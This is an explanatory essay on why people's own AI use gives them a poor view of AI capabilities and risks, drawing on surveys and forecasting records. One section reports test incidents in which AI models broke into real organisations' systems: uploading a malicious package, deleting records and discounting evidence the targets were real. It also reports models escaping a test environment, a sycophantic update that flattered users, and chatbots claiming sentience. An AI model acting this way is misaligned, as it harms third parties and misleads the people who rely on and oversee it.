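In each survey, about half of adults used none of these services, and many of the others had used AI only lightly. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of past-week users did just one or two quick tasks on the day they used AI most. Of those who had used Gemini, 47% had read an AI-generated answer above their Google results, and only 39% had typed a question into Gemini's own site or app. Use has since grown. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

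Few people pay for AI. In the Ipsos survey, 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites PNC Bank card data showing that about 2% of US households pay for an AI subscription, and a Bank of America figure of about 3%.

Even people with access to stronger features may not use them. Many chatbots have a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. In late 2025, only a small fraction of users regularly used such modes, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

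Users also can't always tell which version they have. Some companies switch people to a weaker model once they reach a usage limit. In the Ipsos survey, 18% of past-week users said this happened to them at least once a month, and 25% weren't sure whether it ever did. Of the 165 people with a paid ChatGPT plan, 30% didn't know which one they had.

ChatGPT's voice mode can mislead people about how advanced AI is. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that it ran on a much older and weaker model, though people might expect the version that talks to be the most advanced. When he asked it how recent its knowledge was, it gave a date two years earlier. The gap may have narrowed since then. OpenAI released a new voice model, GPT-Live, in July, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

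Agents are the biggest step up from an ordinary chatbot, and few people had used one by early 2026. In the Ipsos survey, 9% of past-week users, or about one in twenty of all adults, had ever used an AI system that completed tasks on its own. OpenAI has two agents: Codex, which began as a tool for programmers, and ChatGPT Work, which handles other kinds of task. The company's own figures below show how fast they have grown. The first row comes from OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI*, the second from The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) and Wallstreetcn, and the third from the Chinese news site Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

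| 2026 | Weekly users of OpenAI's agents | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Agent users as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year (Codex only) | 2 million | 900 million | 0.2% |
| July | 10 million | 900 million | 1% |
| September | 35 million | 1.2 billion | 3% |

These figures are rounded minimums from a company with an interest in showing growth, and they include anyone who used an agent even once in the week. Still, about 97% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week in September did not use OpenAI's agents.

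Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, describes an OpenAI paper reporting that nearly all the company's staff, including those who aren't developers, had moved from chatbots to agents. Constantin notes that every figure in the paper comes from OpenAI. Even if the true share is somewhat lower, the average OpenAI employee and the average American have used very different products.

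### Models the public can't use

Paying for the best plan doesn't always give access to the best model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The company said the model was so much better at hacking that a general release would be unsafe. About two months later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So someone who asked Fable 5 about a security flaw might have received the weaker model's answer and judged Fable 5 by it.

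Companies also have models they use only internally. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. It said many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Fable 5 caught up with the frontier after a few months, but public products would stop doing so if the companies kept those models internal. Outsiders would then have to rely on what companies, their employees and outside testers told them.

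No amount of personal use can show someone everything the most advanced AI can do. If a public chatbot can do a task, the best models presumably can too, but a chatbot's failure at a task is weak evidence that the best models would also fail.

### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote on X that people's understanding of AI was splitting in two. Many people, he argued, had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point the previous year and let that shape their view of AI too much. They laughed at its odd mistakes, which were real but were poor evidence of what the newest agents could do. Paying for the best model wouldn't have been enough to change their minds, because the most dramatic gains had come in programming, mathematics and research. Someone who asked it for a recipe or a polite email would see little difference.

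He gave two reasons for this unevenness. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests and reward the model thousands of times, but no similar check exists for whether a wedding speech is moving. Programming is also worth more to business customers, so companies assign more of their staff to it.

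The two parts of the argument need separate tests, and the first holds up less well. People tend to associate AI with chatbots. When Pew asked adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% agents. But about half of adults had used an AI service in the week before the Ipsos survey, so their impressions weren't a year old. Most of them used a current free product, which may be weaker than the best paid one but keeps improving.

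Karpathy's description fits people who tried a chatbot and stopped, but the surveys don't show how many there are. Pew asked the 2,502 people who don't use chatbots for their reasons. Distrust of the information was a major reason for 45% of them, and 67% said they were not too likely or not at all likely to use one in the next year. Some may have been put off by an early mistake, which would be an example of the hot stove effect, and others may never have tried a chatbot.

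The evidence for the second half is stronger. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of past-week users had ever used AI to look things up and 59% to write or edit text, but only 37% had used it for technical work such as maths, data analysis or programming. That 37% would include someone who had asked for a spreadsheet formula once. OpenAI and a Harvard economist studied what people did with ChatGPT in 2025. Writing, practical guidance and looking for information made up about 78% of conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of their results.

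A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an older model handles 90% of easy requests and 5% of hard ones, and a newer model handles 96% and 60%.

| User | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, ten easy requests a week | 1 failure a week | 1 failure every two or three weeks |
| Tom, ten hard requests a week | 1 success every two weeks | 6 successes a week |

Tom is sure to notice the change, but Priya might not. She may not even notice the failures, since regular users in the experiment by Warren and colleagues gave right and wrong answers almost the same ratings. Both could describe their experience honestly and still disagree about whether AI had improved much.

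The second half may be going out of date, though. By June 2026, office staff and other knowledge workers made up 20% of Codex's weekly users, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). As agents take on tasks such as preparing a budget or sorting a year of invoices, more people will see what has changed through their own work.

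### When an expert was out of date

Karpathy himself had misjudged agents only months earlier. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in an October 2025 interview, he said agents "just don't work". He said they had no functioning memory and couldn't reliably handle complex computer tasks, and he expected such problems to take about a decade to fix. In November, he was still writing about 80% of his code by hand and leaving 20% to agents, but by December the proportions had reversed.

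He believes that agents crossed a threshold that December. If so, his view in October may have been a fair description of the tools he had. Alternatively, agents may already have been able to do more in October than he had noticed. Either way, he was wrong to expect the remaining problems to last for years, and his years of building and using AI gave him little warning of a change that came within weeks.

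Frequent use did help him notice the change quickly. Someone who programs every day will soon notice when an agent starts finishing the job, while someone who tries an agent once a year may be up to a year behind. One person's account of his own work can't show how quickly experts in general catch up. But if a specialist's judgement can go out of date in two months, a casual user's can too.

Karpathy guessed at the time that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through the same change, while a low single-digit percentage of the public was aware of it. Ipsos found in March that about one adult in twenty had used an agent, which roughly fits his guess about the public.

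### Three ways to fall behind

Three explanations for outdated beliefs are easy to confuse.

1. **Anchoring.** People see the new evidence but stay too close to their first impression.
2. **An outdated sample.** People haven't used a recent version.
3. **No revealing tasks.** People use a recent version but never ask it to do anything that would show the difference.

The term "anchoring" comes from experiments on estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel in front of people and then asking them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The number shifted people's estimates towards it even though they could see that it came from a wheel.

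A first impression of a chatbot is better evidence than a spin of a wheel, so giving it some weight makes sense. The mistake is to go on giving it too much. A simple formula describes this:

belief = *a* × first impression + (1 − *a*) × latest evidence

The value of *a* ranges from 0, for someone who judges only by the latest evidence, to 1, for someone who never changes their mind. Suppose a chatbot could do 40% of the tasks in Omar's job when he first tried it and can now do 80%. The table shows what he would believe in each case if *a* is 0.5 when he is anchored.

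| Explanation | What Omar has done | His estimate | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Tried the new version on his job | 60% | Much more evidence, or a deliberate fresh start |
| Outdated sample | Not tried it since | 40% | Using any recent version for his job |
| No revealing tasks | Uses it daily, but only for recipes | 40% | Giving it his job's tasks, or watching someone do so |

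The first two can look alike in someone who never stopped using the product. Suppose Omar had tried it on his job every month for two years, while its success rate rose steadily from 40% to 80%. If he gave every month equal weight, he would also estimate its success rate at 60%. Equal weighting is the wrong method for a chatbot that keeps improving, though it would be sensible if the chatbot had stayed the same.

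The experiment by Biswas and colleagues offers some support for slow updating, but the ability of its simulated assistant never changed. It shows that people learn slowly, which isn't quite the same as clinging to a first impression. The other two explanations don't require an error in reasoning. Omar could think clearly about what he has seen and still be wrong because he has seen the wrong things.

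Researchers have run few experiments, if any, that give people frontier models or agents and measure whether their beliefs about AI become more accurate. In the closest ones, by Yu and colleagues and by Fernandes and colleagues, people did short tasks with GPT-4o, and their beliefs did not become more accurate.

A direct test could randomly assign 1,500 users of free chatbots to three groups. One would carry on as before, another would get a leading paid agent for a month, and the third would get the agent plus a set of difficult tasks and a way to check the results. A year later, researchers would score everyone's predictions about what AI could do. If people misjudge AI mainly because the products they know are outdated, the agent alone should improve their predictions. If the main reason is that their usual tasks don't reveal what AI can do, they would need the difficult tasks too. Testing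 for anchoring would require a fourth group, of people who had never used a chatbot, to see whether the same evidence changed their beliefs more than it changed the users' beliefs.

Surveys could give a rougher answer at less cost. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly survey that began in October and will repeat the same core questions each time. If it also included questions about what people think AI can do, researchers could compare the answers of agent users with those of everyone else as agents spread. The comparison would have a selection effect, since people who expect a lot from agents are more likely to try them.

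### Who forecast AI progress best?

Forecasts can test beliefs about the frontier, because many eventually turn out right or wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

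Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

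The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar with a large panel. In late summer 2025, it asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

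The experts correctly thought this was more likely than not, at 60%, but they probably expected it to take longer. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and only about 7% by November 2026. Some experts may have thought it more likely to happen in the later years, which would make the early result even more surprising to them. This is only one question, but the error was in the same direction as most of those Todd found.

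Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in spring 2026, both groups expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Like Karpathy, they found that the technology moved faster than they had expected.

The groups in Todd's ranking have different experience with AI. Company leaders see unreleased models, AI experts work with current ones and most of the public uses free chatbots. But experience alone may not explain the ranking, because the groups also differ in training, in how closely they follow the field and in what they stand to gain. Company leaders, for example, have money and reputation at stake in rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel sorts its experts by profession, such as computer scientist or economist, and its other forecasters by their record. It doesn't sort people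 by how much they use AI, so it can't show whether personal use improves forecasts. Its public group also doesn't represent casual users well, because it consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research.

The ranking also rests on less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Most of the questions depend on one thing, the pace of AI progress. A person who expected fast progress would have done well on nearly all of them, and a person who expected slow progress badly. Statisticians adjust for this with a simple formula:

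effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *ρ* is how strongly the errors on any two of them are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 2. If progress had stalled in 2026, the company leaders might have come last and the public first, even though neither group would have formed its views differently.

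Superforecasters are good at judging probabilities from past trends, but in this period their AI forecasts were off by about as much as the public's, so their skill did not make up for being outside the field. This weakens the idea that people underestimated AI only because they reason badly. The result fits better with a shortage of good evidence about the most advanced AI, which using a free chatbot would do little to fix.

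### When experience makes people overrate AI

Heavy users and insiders can make the opposite mistake. Karpathy wrote that professionals who use the best agents for technical work are the most prone to what he jokingly called "AI Psychosis". If people generalise from hard tasks as they did in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, a programmer who sees an agent repair a large program in an hour instead of days may assume that it can also plan a conference or read a floor plan. That assumption is risky while AI's abilities remain so uneven.

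People also share AI's successes more often than its failures. Suppose 100 programmers give an agent a job at which it succeeds one time in five. Twenty of them get an astonishing result, and perhaps ten write about it online. The other 80 have nothing worth posting. Colleagues who read those ten true stories will conclude that the agent usually works, when it usually fails.

After Karpathy changed his mind about agents, he still advised people to "watch them like a hawk", because they build on wrong assumptions without checking them and turn 100 lines of code into 1,000. He also expected 2026 to bring a good deal of "AI hype productivity theater". METR found that developers overestimated how much time AI saved them, which is one reason to take that warning seriously.

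People's social circles can also strengthen their beliefs about AI. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes a conference in Berkeley where many attendees were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will soon match human intelligence and then transform the world. Sceptics who think AI is practically useless were less common there. Someone who works with frontier models and spends weekends with people who do the same will rarely hear a good argument that progress might slow.

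So far, insiders seem to have made smaller errors than the public. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected too little. But the leaders' boldest predictions are still unresolved. Murphy and colleagues report that most of their panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The leaders may again prove more accurate, or they may be extrapolating too far from a run of good results.

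Outsiders can sometimes check an insider's claim without being able to use the model. After Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. People would probably have doubted the whole claim if they relied on a free chatbot, or accepted all of it if they relied on the announcement.

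## Which risks can users see, and which stay hidden?

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe will find out if the sauce curdles, but not if the same chatbot helped a stranger write a scam email. If people learn about risks mainly by using AI, we would expect them to know a lot about bad answers and little about harms that happen elsewhere. A large survey found roughly this pattern.

### What people think of first

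In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 US adults in August 2025 to find out which failure modes people are aware of. A failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system, or its development or use, goes wrong. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 failure modes, and based many of them on reported incidents. Eight experts checked whether the scenarios illustrated the intended failures.

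Each participant read one scenario. Half read only what the user was doing, such as asking for a nut-free recipe, and then described something that could go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong, for example that the recipe included a cereal with nuts, and rated how likely that was.

In the first half, 27.8% described poor output, such as long-winded answers, and 26.7% described made-up answers. Few mentioned malicious use, such as fraud or disinformation, or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in published incident reports. Li and colleagues conclude that people notice failures that appear in the answers they get, but seldom think of those that begin earlier, when developers design and release a system. They also cite a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, in which people thought most risks from chatbots were unlikely, apart from unhelpful answers and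 misinformation.

Non-users raised data collection more often than users did. One non-user said that generative AI is "built on the theft of intellectual properties". Li and colleagues suspect that people who object to how developers gather data refuse to use the products. If so, the difference doesn't show that using AI makes people overlook the problem. The comparison includes only 63 non-users.

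The sample was also unusually familiar with generative AI. Ninety-three per cent used at least one generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey. More than half of the users called themselves proficient. The survey's title mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it. The scenarios may also explain part of the result, because most asked people to imagine being the user, and few people imagine themselves committing a crime.

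People who overlooked a harm could often recognise it once they read about it. In one scenario, a bored user asks Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. About 20 people read only that, and they most often named wasted time (eight people) and injury (four) as consequences. About 20 others also read that Waso had given out a real person's name, email address and phone number, and ten of them named the exposure of private information.

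Participants also knew about some harms that no user could observe. When they explained their opinion of AI's overall impact, 12.8% mentioned job losses and 11.6% mentioned the environment. Using a chatbot doesn't show people how much electricity a data centre consumes, so they must have learned about it elsewhere, probably from the news. The survey therefore measures knowledge from chatbot use and other sources together.

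### Why rare failures escape one person's notice

Some failures appear in ordinary conversations but are too rare for most users to meet. Suppose that one use in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and Leila has used a chatbot 500 times. The chance that she has never seen such a failure is

(1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

If people use chatbots a billion times a day and one use in a thousand goes badly wrong, a million uses go badly wrong each day. The table shows how this number changes with the failure rate.

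| Share of uses that go badly wrong | Chance that 500 uses include none | Failures per day in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 1,000 |

After 500 uses without a failure, Leila can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.6% of uses go badly wrong, but she can't rule out a rate of one in 200. At any rate above 0.6%, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The highest rate that a clean record leaves open is roughly 3 divided by the number of uses. To rule out one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 uses without a failure, which would take ten months at ten a day. Ruling out one in a million at the same pace would take more than 800 years.

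These calculations are too favourable to Leila because they assume that she recognises the failures she sees, which the experiment by Warren and colleagues gives little reason to expect. They also assume that all users encounter failures equally often, when many failures depend on who is asking and about what. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These groups overlap. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

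If Leila had 150 acquaintances who all used ChatGPT, and they were typical users, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Using the chatbot more wouldn't help her see this risk either, because asking it for spreadsheet formulas doesn't show her how it answers someone who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts.

OpenAI's figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, since some users would be ill anyway. The figures are also rough. OpenAI compares detecting these symptoms to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

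### Discounting what seldom happens

People may also give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students to each make three choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, one for each gamble, and each click showed one outcome drawn from that gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

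In one choice, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the risk, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. In the clicking group, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than the odds implied took the risk, as did six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

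Small samples explain much of this. Students clicked a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability would predict. They also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of their clicks predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the latest few results, so it tends to lose influence even on people who have seen it.

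Researchers disagree about how much of people's tendency to underweight rare events is psychological. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the tendency to sampling error, arguing that students had seen the rare event too few times rather than discounted it. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error doesn't explain all of the underweighting. If chatbot users underestimate a failure only because they haven't encountered it, telling them how often it happens could correct their view. If they also discount old experiences, a user who caught a dangerous answer may act six months later as if it had never happened.

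Students who read the odds did the opposite, choosing as if rare events were more likely than they were. People may therefore fear chatbots too much if they know them only from stories about disasters, and too little if they know them only from use. However, the experiment involved small sums and stated the odds, which news stories about AI seldom do. It also measured choices, not beliefs about how likely the losses were.

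### Six kinds of risk

Some harms would stay hidden from users even if they were common. The table sorts risks by whether an ordinary user could observe them.

| Kind of risk | Example | What the user could see | Who is better placed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in answers | A wrong drug dose | The error, if the user checks | Often nobody |
| Slow effects on the user | Growing dependence on a chatbot | Part of it, often late | Friends, doctors, researchers who follow people over time |
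| Harm to third parties | A chatbot gives out a stranger's phone number | The answer, but seldom the damage | The person harmed |
| Misuse by others | A criminal uses AI to write scam messages | At most a message, with no sign of who or what wrote it | AI companies, police |
| Behaviour that appears only in agents | An agent breaks into a computer to finish its task | Nothing, unless the user runs agents and reads their records | Developers, outside testers |
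| Effects on the whole economy | Companies hire fewer translators | His or her own job | Economists with data on many employers |

Slow effects are hard to notice partly because they can be pleasant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be leading people into false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking personal decisions out of their hands. Severe signs of the most common problem, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs of any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

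Sharma and colleagues also found two groups of about 50 cases in which harm seemed to have already happened. In one group, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. One wrote, "it wasn't me". In the other, people had come to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most people in this second group kept their beliefs. The groups may have reacted differently because an angry reply to a message can arrive within minutes, while a believer can fit almost any event into a conspiracy theory.

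The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, could see only single conversations. Someone who regretted a decision a month later, or told a friend instead of Claude, would not appear in their count. They found no cases of people regretting a moral judgement they had left to Claude, but they warn that this doesn't mean there were none.

When a chatbot's answer harms someone else, the user may even be satisfied with it. In another of the Waso scenarios, a student researching a current event receives long excerpts from a paywalled article. The student is satisfied, but the newspaper loses a sale.

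Other people's misuse is even harder for users to see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and scams. A student using Claude for chemistry homework during one of these operations would have noticed nothing. Anthropic could see them because it can examine how people use its models, but its report covers only the ones it caught.

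AI's effects on the economy reach everyone, but people can learn little about them from their own experience. A translator who loses a client can't tell whether the client switched to AI, ran short of money or found someone cheaper. A colleague who uses AI and has more work than ever might conclude from that alone that AI creates jobs.

### Models that broke into real systems

Security tests provide the clearest recent example of a risk that users could not have seen. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident and a fuller analysis in September. All four happened in exercises where a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but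 a set-up error had left it connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It stopped when it recognised that the systems were unrelated to the exercise. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

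Users could not have discovered this by chatting. The models had been told to hack, and they worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products. Anthropic didn't notice at the time either. It found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, but didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

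Reading Anthropic's first report would not have been enough to understand the incidents either. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had played down good evidence that the systems were real. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

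The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and found that the safeguards on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The models also kept to their assigned task and did not try to hide their actions. A user who says their chatbot has never done anything like this is therefore probably right, but that experience gives them no evidence about agents with more freedom.

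OpenAI had a similar problem. About a week before Anthropic's first report, it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted its own models' behaviour, and the company has given METR access to its records for an independent investigation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took the harmful action only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

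### When users notice first

Users do sometimes detect a problem before the people who built the system. In March 2026, programmers began complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had got worse. By mid-April, Fortune (2026) was reporting a wave of such complaints, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune reported later that month. Nine days after the first of those stories, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that the users had been right. The company had made three changes:

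- On 4 March, it reduced how long the models reasoned by default, and reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, so that the model seemed forgetful. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the models to keep their replies short, which made their code worse. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

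Anthropic's staff used the product every day and tested it, but at first could not reproduce the problems. The company thanked the users who sent in reports or posted examples its engineers could reproduce.

These users were well placed to notice because they had used the same tool for weeks, so they could compare its performance over time and quickly see when its code didn't work. Anthropic had also announced the first change inside the product. But some users are always unhappy, and Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback.

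ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is a more mixed case. An update to GPT-4o made it so eager to please that it validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had passed the company's tests and that the small group of users who tried it first had liked it. Users then complained that the model had gone too far, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

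But users had also helped cause the problem. The update gave more influence to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. People liked the flattery when they rated one answer at a time, but those who had used the old version and could compare examples in public saw the problem.

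Reports of delusions also passed from users to researchers. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes an early review by psychiatrists of 17 cases in which a chatbot seemed to have fed someone's psychosis. They took all 17 from news articles published between April and June 2025. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The researchers found many of these people through a support group. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

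However, PsyPost reports that the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard had predicted chatbot-fuelled delusions two years before these stories appeared. The people affected often recognised the harm late. One accountant spent up to 16 hours a day talking to ChatGPT before he realised something was wrong.

Pooling users' reports helps reveal rare failures. If 10,000 people each use a chatbot 500 times, a failure that happens once in 1,000 uses will happen about 5,000 times. If one in 100 of those failures leads to a public complaint, the 50 complaints will be enough for a journalist or an engineer to notice, even though most users may never have seen the failure.

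Fifty complaints can't show how common the failure is, because nobody knows how many people experienced it and didn't report it. Similarly, the psychiatrists' 17 cases showed that chatbots might feed delusions, but not whether this was happening to dozens of people or hundreds of thousands. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible symptoms, which only the company had the data to calculate, but the estimate didn't measure how many people a chatbot had harmed.

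## Does using AI make people more or less worried about it?

Frequent chatbot users tend to see less risk in chatbots than people who seldom use them. Yet since 2021 Americans have come to use AI more and worry about it more. Young adults, most of whom use chatbots, are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society. These findings can all be true because some compare individuals while others compare age groups or years, and because the researchers asked about different risks.

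### Frequent users see less risk

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 US chatbot users in December 2024 for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. They asked how much people trusted chatbots, how fair they thought chatbots were, and how likely they thought chatbots were to produce things such as stereotypes, threats or false information. They sorted people into three groups, ranging from sceptics, who saw high risk and had little trust, to confident adopters, who saw low risk and had a lot of trust. How often people used chatbots distinguished the groups better than anything else.

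Other surveys also found that people who use generative AI tend to view it more positively. In the survey by Li and colleagues, users were overwhelmingly positive about its capabilities and impact, while most of the few non-users had a negative opinion of both. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), computing students who used generative AI more had more positive attitudes toward it, but using it for programming was only weakly associated with being less worried.

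Tolsdorf and colleagues asked only about problems that a user could see in a chatbot's answers. They left out malicious use, environmental damage and economic harm because these go beyond a single conversation. Their result therefore means that frequent users expect fewer bad answers, but those users could still fear losing their jobs.

Knowing about AI may affect people's worry differently from using it. Lee and colleagues found that people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT thought AI riskier, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 people, frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, but those with a deeper technical understanding were more cautious. Tully and colleagues, however, found that people who scored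 lower on a test of AI knowledge feared AI more. The studies may have measured different things, since an expert can rate a risk as high without feeling afraid, and people can fear AI without being able to name a risk. The link between knowledge and worry remains unsettled.

### Why age groups can mislead

In February 2026, 66% of US adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). Adults under 30 were also the age group most likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years. Olson concludes from these figures, in *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried*, that the heaviest users are the most convinced that AI will do harm.

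That doesn't follow. An age group with many users also has many worried people, but the worried people may not be the users. In any group, the overall share who are worried is an average:

share worried = *u* × share of users worried + (1 − *u*) × share of non-users worried

Here *u* is the share of the group who use chatbots. The second and third columns are Pew's figures. The last two are invented, based on the assumption that users in every age group are 10 points less likely than non-users to expect harm.

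| Age | Use chatbots (Pew) | Expect harm to society (Pew) | Users who expect harm (invented) | Non-users who expect harm (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 45% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 35% | 45% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 32% | 42% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 27% | 37% |

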